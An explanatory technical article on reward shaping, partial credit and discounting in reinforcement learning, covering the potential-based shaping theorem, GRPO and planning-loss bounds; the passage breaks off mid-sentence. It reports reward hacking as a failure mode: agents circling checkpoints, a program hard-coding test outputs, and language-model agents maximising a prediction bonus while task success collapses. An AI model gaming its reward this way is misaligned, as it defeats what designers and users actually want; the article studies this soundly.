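# Partial credit, heavy discounting and reward shaping in reinforcement learning

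## Why agents need extra learning signal, and three ways to supply it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an unfamiliar environment, without being shown the correct actions. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the "carrot-and-stick approach" and lists helicopter piloting, backgammon and Go among its successes. More recently, developers have used it to train language models on mathematics and programming problems.

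Reinforcement learning works best when reward comes often. In the Atari video games that became a standard test in the 2010s, the reward is the change in the game score, which in many of the games moves within seconds. Other tasks give reward only at the end, for winning a game or writing a program that runs correctly, and an agent that starts out acting at random may never earn any. Designers have three common remedies. Partial credit rewards intermediate behaviour that looks like progress. Reward shaping adds bonuses and penalties to the task's own reward. Heavy discounting reduces the weight of distant rewards more steeply than the task warrants. Each remedy changes what the agent learns to maximise, so the agent can do very well on the new objective and still fail at the task.

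### A maze with twenty forks

Suppose a maze has twenty forks in a row. At each fork, one turn leads onward and the other leads to a dead end, which ends the attempt. The correct turn at the last fork leads to the exit. The state is the fork where the agent stands, the action is turning left or right, and an episode is one attempt, from the entrance to the exit or a dead end. The reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else.

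The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Here twenty numbers are enough to write it down, one probability of turning left for each fork; in larger tasks a neural network computes the probabilities. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the return in the maze is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from there under a given policy. If γ = 1 and the agent turns at random, the last fork has a value of 1/2, the fork before it 1/4, and the entrance 1/2²⁰. If the agent always turns the right way, every fork has a value of 1.

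Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, random play reaches the exit about once in a million episodes. An agent that makes ten thousand attempts has less than a 1% chance of succeeding even once. A reward like this is called sparse because it is zero almost everywhere.

One might think that ten thousand failures would at least teach the agent what to avoid. They do not. Many learning algorithms work by comparing what happened with what the agent's current estimates predicted, and they adjust the estimates in proportion to the difference. A widely used form of the difference is

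δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the estimated value of the present state and V(s′) that of the next one. If all estimates start at zero and every reward so far was zero, then δ is zero too, and nothing changes. Walking into a dead end yields 0, and so does walking on to the next fork, so the data contain no difference between a right turn and a wrong one. (Starting the estimates above zero gets around part of this, because failures then lower the estimates of the actions the agent has tried and make the untried ones look better. It speeds up the search, but it gives no hint of where the exit is.)

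Suppose the agent also gets a small reward for making the fifth correct turn. Random play gets that far once in 2⁵ = 32 episodes on average, so the same ten thousand attempts produce about 312 rewards instead of, most likely, none. Adding checkpoints after the tenth and fifteenth turns splits one search through 2²⁰ sequences into four searches through 2⁵ each. In the ideal case, where the agent masters each stretch of five forks the first time it gets through, the expected search is 4 × 32 = 128 episodes. Real agents need many repetitions of each stretch, but they could take thousands of times as many episodes and still need fewer than the roughly one million expected without checkpoints.

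The designer has to know that a checkpoint, such as the fifth correct fork, lies on the way to the exit. A checkpoint in a side passage would train the agent just as efficiently to walk into that passage.

### Finding the reward, and knowing what earned it

The maze is hard because the agent almost never finds the reward, which is an exploration problem. Once it finds the exit, learning the route is easy because a single success reveals all twenty correct turns.

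Suppose instead that every turn in the maze leads onward, so every episode ends at the exit, but the exit gives a reward of 1 only if the agent picked up a key by turning left at the third fork. Random play now earns the reward in half of all episodes, so exploration is easy. But after one success, the agent can't tell which of its twenty turns mattered. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called credit assignment. Repetition solves the problem here, because the chance that a given irrelevant turn went the same way in all of ten successes is only 1 in 512. The number of repetitions needed grows quickly when episodes contain thousands of actions and luck affects the outcome.

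Sparse rewards tend to cause both problems at once, and teaching material often lists them together. *Reward Engineering*, a set of university lecture slides by Hahsler, lists slow learning, excessive exploration and the credit assignment problem as consequences of rewarding an agent only when it wins. The two problems are still worth separating, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

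Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe credit assignment as the principal challenge for agents that learn from environmental reward. They consider it particularly difficult when the only reward that distinguishes good behaviour from bad comes at the end of the task. Their system, TAMER, addresses this with a human trainer, who watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval shortly after each piece of behaviour. The program learns to predict those signals and picks the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future rewards, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. This can work because an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before judging it, so the agent does not need to. When designers build more foresight into the reward, the agent needs less of its own, but more depends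 on the designer being right. This tradeoff is central to much of the discussion of all three tools below.

### What each tool does

Partial credit is reward for behaviour that looks like progress but does not complete the task, such as reaching a checkpoint in the maze. It mainly helps with the exploration problem, because it puts rewards where an untrained agent can find them. It also helps with credit assignment, because only five actions could have led to a reward at the fifth fork.

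Reward shaping is the broader practice of adding bonuses or penalties to the task reward to make learning faster. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* (Wiewiora, 2017) defines it as supplementing the "natural" reward that most problems have, such as a win or loss in a game or profit in finance, with further rewards for progress toward a good solution. The agent can receive these bonuses before it reaches a milestone. For example, a designer could give the maze agent a small reward at every fork based on its distance from the exit, so that it gets immediate feedback on each turn.

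A checkpoint bonus added to the exit reward is both partial credit and shaping. Hahsler presents one-time rewards for milestones, such as picking up a key or opening a door, as a simplified version of potential-based shaping, the form of bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But partial credit can also replace the task reward. For a programming problem with ten tests, a binary reward is 1 if the program passes all ten and 0 otherwise. Using the pass rate instead gives 0.9 to a program that passes nine, with no separate task reward underneath. A designer who has added bonuses can shrink them to zero late in training and keep the original reward, but one who has replaced the reward has to switch back to it deliberately.

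Heavy discounting adds no reward and doesn't help exploration. An agent that has never found the exit has received only zero rewards, and discounting leaves them at zero. Discounting can, however, make credit assignment easier. In a task with a reward at every step, the return after an action includes all later rewards, most of which have little to do with that action. A lower discount factor removes much of this noise, but relies on the assumption that causes lie close to their effects. This assumption is false in the maze with the key, where the third turn determines a reward seventeen turns later, so heavy discounting weakens the one connection the agent has to learn.

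### Discount rates and discount factors

The vocabulary of discounting invites mistakes, because two numbers that describe the same thing run in opposite directions. Economists usually speak of a discount rate ρ, which works like an interest rate in reverse: a reward one step away is worth its face value divided by 1 + ρ. Reinforcement learning algorithms use the factor γ by which the reward is multiplied. The two are related by

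γ = 1/(1 + ρ).

A rate of about 11% per step therefore gives γ = 0.9, and a rate of about 1% gives γ = 0.99. A higher discount rate means a lower discount factor, so the future counts for less. When the factor is close to 1, the future counts for almost as much as the present.

The literature does not always distinguish the discount rate from the discount factor. Leike, for example, calls γ a "discount rate", although a higher γ makes the agent more patient. The safest way to interpret a claim about "high discounting" is to check the number, since a value close to 1 is almost certainly the discount factor.

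Either number gives an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps ahead that carry most of the weight in the return. The formula comes from a geometric series, because a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this sum is 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards. The first ten steps then carry about 65% of the total weight, and later steps carry the remaining 35%, with the weight shrinking at each step. The last column of the table shows, for each factor, how much the exit of the original maze is worth at the first fork to an agent that makes every turn correctly.

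| Discount factor γ | Discount rate ρ | Effective horizon | Worth of the exit from the first fork (γ¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 2 steps | 0.000002 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 steps | 0.135 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 steps | 0.826 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 steps | 0.981 |

Whether a discount rate is too high depends on the task. In some tasks, earlier rewards are worth more, because money earns interest or a machine may break down. If a process has a 10% chance of ending at each step, γ = 0.9 represents that risk. In many other tasks, delay doesn't matter; a win at chess after sixty moves is as good as a win after thirty. Designers sometimes train with steeper discounting than the task's own objective implies. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, call this using an "artificially low discount factor", which is the same as an artificially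 high discount rate. They write that the usual assumption is that this speeds up computation at the expense of the solution, but they found that it could also improve the solution, and give Tetris as an example.

Readers of any experiment therefore need to know which discount factor the agent trained with and which one the experimenter used to score it. *Reward Tweaking* (2020), a paper on planning over short horizons, describes an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that varied the training factor between 0.9 and 1 but always scored the agent on the undiscounted total (γ = 1). The agent scored best when it trained with a factor of about 0.99, even though the score was undiscounted. Performance fell above 0.99 because learning became unstable, and below 0.99 because the agent planned over too short a horizon.

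### Where the word "shaping" comes from

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had studied the reinforcement of successive approximations with automatic equipment in the 1930s, but he first shaped a behaviour by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis (Peterson, 2004, *A day of great illumination*). There, a pigeon learned to bowl by knocking a small wooden ball toward toy pins with its beak. The word first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's article *How to Teach Animals*, according to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*. One of the article's exercises was to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall, rewards the dog whenever its head rises above the line, and then moves to a higher line.

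In shaping as Skinner described it, the trainer stops rewarding the dog for reaching the lower line once it can reach the higher one. Knox and Stone point out that in reinforcement learning, "shaping" sometimes keeps that older sense but more often refers to methods that merge the extra signal and the environment's reward into one. These methods don't require the extra reward to stop, so an agent can keep collecting it for an early approximation long after that approximation has served its purpose.

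### The true objective and the proxy

The true objective is what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is what the agent trains on instead. Designers usually have a reason for using a proxy. Booth, Knox and colleagues observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches a task's true performance metric is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and that practitioners often replace it because it is hard to learn from.

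With partial credit and shaping, the gap is easy to see because someone has added a term to the reward. If the maze's checkpoint gives a reward on every visit and the agent can walk back to it, the agent may earn more by circling there than by leaving. The gap is subtler for the pass rate in the programming example. A perfect program gets the highest reward under both the pass rate and the binary reward, but the two reward imperfect programs differently, and an agent in training produces mostly imperfect programs. A program that passes nine tests out of ten may be useless to its user and still get 90% of the available reward.

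Even when the rewards stay the same, discounting can make the best policy for training differ from the best policy for the task. Suppose the original maze also had a side door at the first fork that gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the episode. Under the task's own undiscounted objective, an agent that knows the way should walk on, because the exit gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99 it should still walk on, because the exit's discounted value at the fork is 0.826. With γ = 0.9 that value falls to 0.135, and the side door becomes the best choice. An agent that takes it is acting optimally under its training objective, so further training at that discount factor will not bring it to the exit.

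## Theory of reward shaping: which bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give two stock examples similar to the agent that circles at a maze's checkpoint: a bicycle that rides in circles and a soccer robot that keeps touching the ball without trying to score. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures like these to the form of the bonus and proved which form avoids them.

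The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), the state's potential. On each move from s to s′ the agent then receives, on top of the task reward, the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. Even if the designer gives the highest potentials to the dead ends of a maze, the best route stays the same, though the agent may take much longer to find it. The theorem also shows that any other kind of bonus makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

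### A loop that earns nothing

Suppose three states A, B and C form a loop and have potentials 0, 5 and 8, with γ = 0.9. The table compares the potential-based bonus with a simpler rule that rewards the steps from A to B and from B to C but does not penalise the return to A.

| Move | Potential-based bonus | Reward for progress only |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 5 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 3 |
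| C to A | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 |
| One lap, discounted | 4.5 + 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.81 × 8 = 0 | 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 |

The simpler rule yields 8 per lap, or 7.7 after discounting. Circling forever is then worth 7.7/(1 − 0.729), about 28.4, so the agent will ignore any exit from A worth less. Under the potential-based bonus, the step back to A subtracts exactly what the two steps forward added.

### The proof

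Add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that visits s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The first bonus contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second, after discounting, contributes −γΦ(s₁). The same happens to every state in between, and only the two ends survive:

Σ γᵗF(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

This is called a telescoping sum. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on reward models for robotic manipulation, uses the same cancellation to justify its bonus. The first term disappears if the last state has a potential of zero, or if the episode never ends and γ is below 1 (with bounded potentials). This leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change because it depends only on the starting state.

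That settles the choice between whole policies from a given start. To see that the best action is unchanged at every state along the way, let Q(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

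Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the task reward plus the bonus. So Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task, and since that equation has only one solution,

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s),

where Q′ is the value with the bonus. Every action available in s loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, points out that the identity holds for any policy the agent might follow, optimal or not. A policy that falls 3 short of the best return with the bonus therefore falls 3 short without it.

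The telescoping sum also shows that a loop can earn a positive bonus without giving the agent a reason to circle. This qualifies the description in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) of the guarantee as one that no cycle of states gives a net benefit. If all three potentials in the example are lowered by 10, a lap from A earns 2.71. Lapping forever earns bonuses that add up to 10, but leaving A for an exit with potential zero earns the same amount at once, 0 − (−10) = 10.

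### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The proof of the second half builds an environment in which a bonus of any other form does harm. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a version modelled on the original. (They extend the theorem to games with several players, where each player may have its own potential and the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone, stay the same.)

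Their environment has three states. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where nothing further happens, or go there through s₂. If the two routes always earned the same discounted bonus, F would be a potential difference, with Φ(s) defined as minus the bonus for moving from s straight to s₃. So if F is not a potential difference, the totals must differ for some choice of states. If the route through s₂ earns Δ more in bonuses and the direct route earns a task reward of Δ/2, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without the bonus and worse by Δ/2 with it.

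A bonus rule might give 5 for arriving at B and 3 for arriving at C, where the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, going from A to C through B earns a bonus of 7.7 and going directly earns 3, so the difference, Δ, is 4.7. If the direct route also earns a task reward of 2.35, its total is 5.35, which is still less than 7.7, so an agent trained on the sum of bonus and task reward takes the detour.

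The proof shows that any bonus that is not potential-based changes the best behaviour in some environment, which may not be the designer's own. In the maze with twenty forks, an extra 0.1 for every correct turn is harmless, since the agent cannot go back and repeat a turn. That bonus is not potential-based, because it widens the gap in value between right and wrong turns, which a potential-based bonus would leave unchanged.

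Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the complete set of harmless changes for a given environment. Their question came from reward learning, where a program infers a reward from human behaviour or judgments and several rewards may fit equally well. A new reward R₂ keeps the optimal policies of the old one exactly when some function Ψ of the states satisfies

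E[R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Ψ acts as the value function of the new task. In effect, the designer may do anything to the rewards as long as the right actions stay right, and checking that generally requires knowing the right actions already. Potential-based shaping is useful because it needs no such check.

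*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) states a related condition for agents rewarded on intermediate steps: at every point in the interaction, each action that maximises the step rewards must also maximise the final outcome.

Skalse and colleagues also show that some changes to the reward preserve more than the optimal policy. Many agents explore with a softmax policy, which picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. The table shows how three kinds of change affect this policy and the ranking of whole episodes by return.

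| Change to the reward | Optimal policies | Softmax policy | Ranking of whole episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based bonus | Same | Same | Same if all starting states share one potential |
| Multiplying by a positive constant | Same | Changes | Same |
| Moving reward between the possible results of an action, with the same average | Same | Same | Can change |

A potential-based bonus can reverse the ranking of two clips from the middle of an episode, because the clips may begin and end in states with different potentials.

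### The discount factor and the end of the episode

The bonuses cancel only if they use the same γ as the return. A natural mistake is to reward plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while training with γ = 0.9. The bonuses around the loop are then 5, 3 and −8, which add up to zero, but the agent maximises their discounted sum, which is 5 + 2.7 − 6.48 = 1.22 for one lap and about 4.5 for circling forever. If A has an exit worth 4, the agent will keep circling, even though taking the exit is the best behaviour under the original reward.

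To see where the 1.22 comes from, write g for the factor in the bonus and split the bonus in two:

gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′).

The bracket is a potential-based bonus and leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The remainder is an extra reward for entering states with high scores, here 0.1 × 5 at B and 0.1 × 8 at C. If the mismatch is reversed (0.9 in the bonus, no discounting in the return), the remainder becomes a penalty, and a long route through promising states can lose to a short one that leads nowhere. Anyone who lowers the training discount factor to make learning easier has to change the discount factor in the bonus to match.

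The second condition concerns the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T). *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) notes that this term vanishes by itself only in tasks that never end. In tasks that end, the designer has to remove it, for example by giving every final state a potential of zero.

Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero when an episode ends at a time limit. Suppose an undiscounted maze has an exit worth 1, and the potential is 0 at the entrance, 2 at the square beside the exit and 0 at the exit. An agent that leaves the maze gets a total of 1, but an agent that stands beside the exit until time runs out gets 2. If the designer also sets the potential to zero at the time limit, the last step subtracts 2 from the waiting agent's total, which falls to 0.

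A non-zero final potential leaves the best policy unchanged if it adds the same amount to every policy's return. This happens in a small undiscounted example in Klassen's slides, where every episode ends at a goal with a potential of 9.

### A potential as a first guess

Wiewiora's 2003 note gives another explanation of the theorem by comparing two learners that each keep a table of estimates of Q(s,a) and correct it after every step. One starts with zeros in its table and receives the potential-based bonus. The other receives no bonus but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in s.

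After the first step from s to s′, the first learner's correction is proportional to r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where everything after r is the bonus. The second learner gets no bonus, but its estimates for s′ and s supply the same two terms, so its correction is identical. By induction, the two make identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state and so does not affect which action looks best. Both learners therefore choose actions in the same way under the usual rules, including softmax and the rule that takes the best-looking action except for an occasional random one. Wiewiora proves the result for Q-learning and extends it to related methods.

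A potential is thus a first guess at how good each state is, and experience corrects a wrong guess as it would any other starting estimate. For a task with a finite list of states, Wiewiora advises entering these guesses as the starting values in the value table and leaving the reward unchanged. The bonus may still be useful when states are continuous.

The best potential Φ(s) is the optimal value of s, although a designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent. With this potential, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, and the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. In the maze with γ = 1, every fork has an optimal value of 1, while the dead ends and the exit have potential zero because they are terminal. A wrong turn therefore earns −1 immediately, while a correct turn earns a bonus of 0. At the last correct turn, a bonus of −1 cancels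 the exit's reward of 1. An agent that remembers its mistakes needs at most twenty failures to learn the whole route.

In practice, designers look for a rough estimate of the optimal value to use as the potential. Klassen describes a grid world from the 1999 paper in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8, otherwise going in a random direction. The potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. In a second grid, the agent has to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rises with each flag. This is a safe form of partial credit because the agent cannot gain the same increase twice without first losing it.

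### Potentials that change, and potentials that carry advice

Designers may want to revise the potential during training, or to learn it. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012, by Behboudian and colleagues' account, that this keeps the guarantee if the bonus uses each potential as it stands when the agent arrives in the state:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

The same number is then added on arrival at s′ and subtracted on departure, so the sum still telescopes. If a program recalculates the potential of s′ in between, the two numbers no longer match and the differences accumulate.

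A designer might want to give advice such as "turn right here", which is hard to express with a potential that depends only on the state. Letting the potential depend on the action as well makes this easier, but it can change which action the agent prefers. The sum telescopes as before and leaves −Φ(s₀,a₀), which now depends on the action the agent chooses. To recover the original preferences, the agent must add Φ(s,a) back to its estimates before it picks an action.

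In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns any advice into a potential of this kind. A second learner runs alongside the agent and adjusts Φ until the bonus approximates the advice. They argued that if Φ starts at zero, the agent has nothing to add back and can act directly on its shaped estimates. Behboudian and colleagues found that this argument is wrong because the quantity to add back at time t is the current potential Φₜ(s,a), which is no longer zero once the second learner has learned anything.

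They demonstrated it on a two-by-two grid, with advice that always pointed away from the goal. The agent trained with the 2015 method never settled on the shortest path, even with more exploration. Adding back the current potential fixed that. But with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice drives the potential further and further below zero, so the current potential added back to a recommended action is more negative than the earlier values used in its bonus, which discourages that action.

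Behboudian and colleagues propose leaving the reward unchanged, so that the agent learns the original values, and using the advice only to bias its choice of action. The bias shrinks to zero during training. This worked with both good and bad advice in their small test problems, but they chose how fast the bias shrank according to how good the advice was, which a designer may not know in advance.

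### Why comparisons of whole episodes cancel the bonus

The telescoping sum has an awkward consequence for training language models. A common algorithm there is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. As Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, describe it, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a checker gives answer g a reward R_g, and every token (roughly, every word or piece of a word) in that answer gets the same credit:

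A_g = (R_g − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If the designer adds a potential-based bonus at every token, without discounting, each answer's total reward becomes R_g − Φ(x), because all answers start from the same prompt x and their final potentials are zero. The group's mean also falls by Φ(x), and its standard deviation does not change. For example, four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 and a prompt potential of 0.3 have shaped totals of 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and 0.7. Their differences from the mean are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, as before. The model's update is therefore the same as without the bonus, however well the designer chose the potential. This is true of any method that only compares whole-episode totals from a common start.

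Giving the final states different potentials avoids the cancellation, but shaping is then no longer guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. *PhysEDA* (2026), on learning methods for electronic design automation, uses such potentials. Every episode starts from an empty layout, so the starting potential is a constant that the algorithm's baseline absorbs, while the final potential depends on the finished layout. The shaping therefore amounts to an extra reward for certain layouts. *PhysEDA* builds its potential to correlate with the simulator's reward, and the bonus is safe only to the extent that the same layout is best under both.

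*HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves the constant-shift result for a program that decides when a language model should search, draft, check or revise. If the potential is zero at the end, the expected shaped return of any policy equals its expected task return minus a number that depends only on the starting states. Yi and Song also prove that a direct bonus for an action such as checking can change the best policy. In their experiments, they set all potentials to zero and trained on the final result alone.

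Potentials can make a difference when the algorithm credits each step separately. Singh and colleagues tested such a scheme on mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points, had the model finish it several times from each cut, and took the share of correct endings as the value of the text so far. The credit for a segment is the change in this value across the segment, which is a potential difference with γ = 1. Suppose the estimated chance of success goes from 0.5 at the prompt to 0.75 after the first segment, then to 0.25 and finally to 0. The credits are +0.25, −0.5 and −0.25. Their sum, −0.5, reflects only that the solution failed, while the separate credits show that the worst step was in the second segment.

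*PGPO* (2026) does something similar for agents that act over many turns, estimating potentials from groups of attempts that pass through the same state.

The theorem does not automatically cover these schemes. It assumes that the agent adds up all later bonuses, which an algorithm does not do if it credits each segment only with its own bonus. The estimates also depend on the model's current behaviour and change as it learns. If the estimates are accurate, the differences between them from one step to the next are a sound measure of how much each step helped the current policy, but that argument is separate from Ng and colleagues'.

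*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a bonus that resembles potential-based shaping but can fail badly. Wang trained language-model agents on text-based household and shopping tasks and rewarded each step by the change in how well the model predicted its next observation. The bonuses telescope, and their sum over an episode can never exceed 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a household task. But the agent can raise the potential by changing its predictions or choosing predictable places, so the potential is not a fixed score for states. All eleven runs that kept the bonus together with GRPO's usual normalisation collapsed. In the household runs, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero.

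The cause was the division by the standard deviation. Wang's system treated each step as a separate sample and normalised across all steps in a group. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and the bonus supplies most of the remaining variation. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes these small differences as large as those in any other group. A smaller coefficient on the bonus shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor, so the coefficient cancels, and runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed. When Wang removed only the division, performance returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus. This is one researcher's preprint on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but the algebra does not depend on model size.

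### Speed, and policies that fall short of the best

Shaping is usually meant to speed up learning, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Wiewiora warns that a learner whose starting estimates are below the true values can take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time, whereas optimistic estimates keep that time polynomial in deterministic environments. A potential works like a set of starting estimates, so a badly chosen one can cause the same delay.

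Even an informative potential can slow training if the agent must compute it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the extra endings made up 91% of the text the model generated. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scheme beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. When both methods generated the same amount of text, the scheme completed only 50 updates to GRPO's 584 and finished 14.3 points behind.

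The theorem also does not determine what an agent does before it has learned the best policy. The bonus doesn't change how far any given policy falls short of the best one, but it does affect which policies the agent goes through while learning. If a maze's exit is just behind a wall and the potential measures straight-line distance to the exit, the spot beside the wall looks like the best place in the maze early in training. The agent will keep returning there until experience has lowered its estimates of that spot. If training stops too soon, the agent stays at the wall. If there is a pit beside the wall, a real robot may fall in many times before it learns to avoid it.

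The guarantee also applies to the task reward as written. If a program can pass a coding problem's tests by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs, it earns the maximum reward before shaping and remains optimal under any potential the designer chooses.

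## Theory of heavy discounting: what a short horizon buys and what it hides

Unlike potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy, heavy discounting can change which policy is best. Designers accept that risk because heavy discounting makes learning easier.

### What gets easier

If the reward at each step contains independent random noise with variance 1, the return has variance 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.9. An agent trained with γ = 0.9 therefore needs roughly a tenth as many episodes to average out the noise.

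A lower discount factor also limits how far errors spread. When an algorithm updates a value estimate using the estimate for the next state, it carries over γ times that estimate's error. If each update adds an error of ε, the total is ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99 and 10ε at γ = 0.9.

Another advantage of a short horizon is that the agent has fewer policies to choose among. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, considered an agent that knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy of taking the action with the highest immediate reward can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal in some environment with those rewards, and every policy that was already a candidate remains one. In a task with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies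 are candidates once γ is high enough, unless the agent can get the maximum reward in every state.

Raising γ never rules out a policy that could be optimal at a lower γ. The proof works by slowing the environment down. If a policy is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.5, it is also optimal at γ = 0.9 in a copy of that environment where the agent stays put, on average, in eight steps out of nine. When a lower γ leaves fewer candidate policies, an agent that learns from little data is less likely to overfit by picking a policy that looks good only because of accidents in the data.

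### The planning-loss bound

Jiang and colleagues turned this into a bound on how much an agent can lose. Their agent estimates from data where each action leads, computes the policy that would be optimal under those estimates with a training factor γ, and then follows it in the real environment. The experimenter scores it with the task's own factor γₑ, which is at least as high. The planning loss is the largest gap, over all starting states, between this score and that of the truly optimal policy. With probability at least 1 − p,

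loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/p)/(2n)).

Here R is the maximum reward per step (the minimum is zero), |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state.

The first term, the bias, bounds the loss from planning with γ instead of γₑ. It equals R/(1 − γₑ) − R/(1 − γ), the difference between the values of a stream of maximum rewards under the two discount factors. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, this is 100R − 10R = 90R. No policy can score more than 100R, so the bias term alone allows a loss of up to 90% of the maximum possible score. The term is zero when γ = γₑ.

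The second term covers estimation error. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors spreading between states, as above. The other arises because a mistake about where an action leads can cause a larger error when values are larger, and values can reach R/(1 − γ). Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces 1/(1 − γ)² from 10,000 to 100. More data also shrinks this term, but only in proportion to 1/√n, so matching that reduction at γ = 0.99 would take 10,000 times as much data.

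The number of policies matters less in small tasks because it appears inside a logarithm. With ten states, two actions and p = 0.05, going from all 1,024 policies to one reduces the square root by less than a third. The number of policies can matter much more in a task with many states, because its logarithm grows with the number of states.

### Why the method works when the bound is so loose

In the same small task, with ten observations of each action in each state, the estimation term at γ = 0.9 is about 165, which brings the bound to 255. The loss cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when it is below 100. That takes about 2,700 observations of each action in each state at γ = 0.9, and about 272,000 at γ = 0.99.

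Jiang and colleagues found that short horizons helped when the agent had far less data than that. They generated 1,000 random tasks, each with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent 5 to 50 recorded sequences of ten random actions, averaging 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. With γₑ = 0.99, the best training factor averaged below about 0.65 at every amount of data and rose with more data. In the task they plotted in detail, the average loss stayed under about 5 units at every training factor, including zero.

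The bias term is so large because the proof assumes that the optimal policy earns the maximum reward at every distant step and the short-sighted policy earns none. In the random tasks, however, rewards were available in every state, so a short-sighted agent kept earning them. Each action also led to one of five states at random, so a poor choice soon stopped mattering.

Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for properties of a task that limit the bias. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task.) One of their bounds uses two numbers. The first, κ, is the largest difference in value between any two states at the training factor. The second, D, measures how much the choice of action affects where the agent goes next, from 0 for no effect to 2 for completely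 different destinations:

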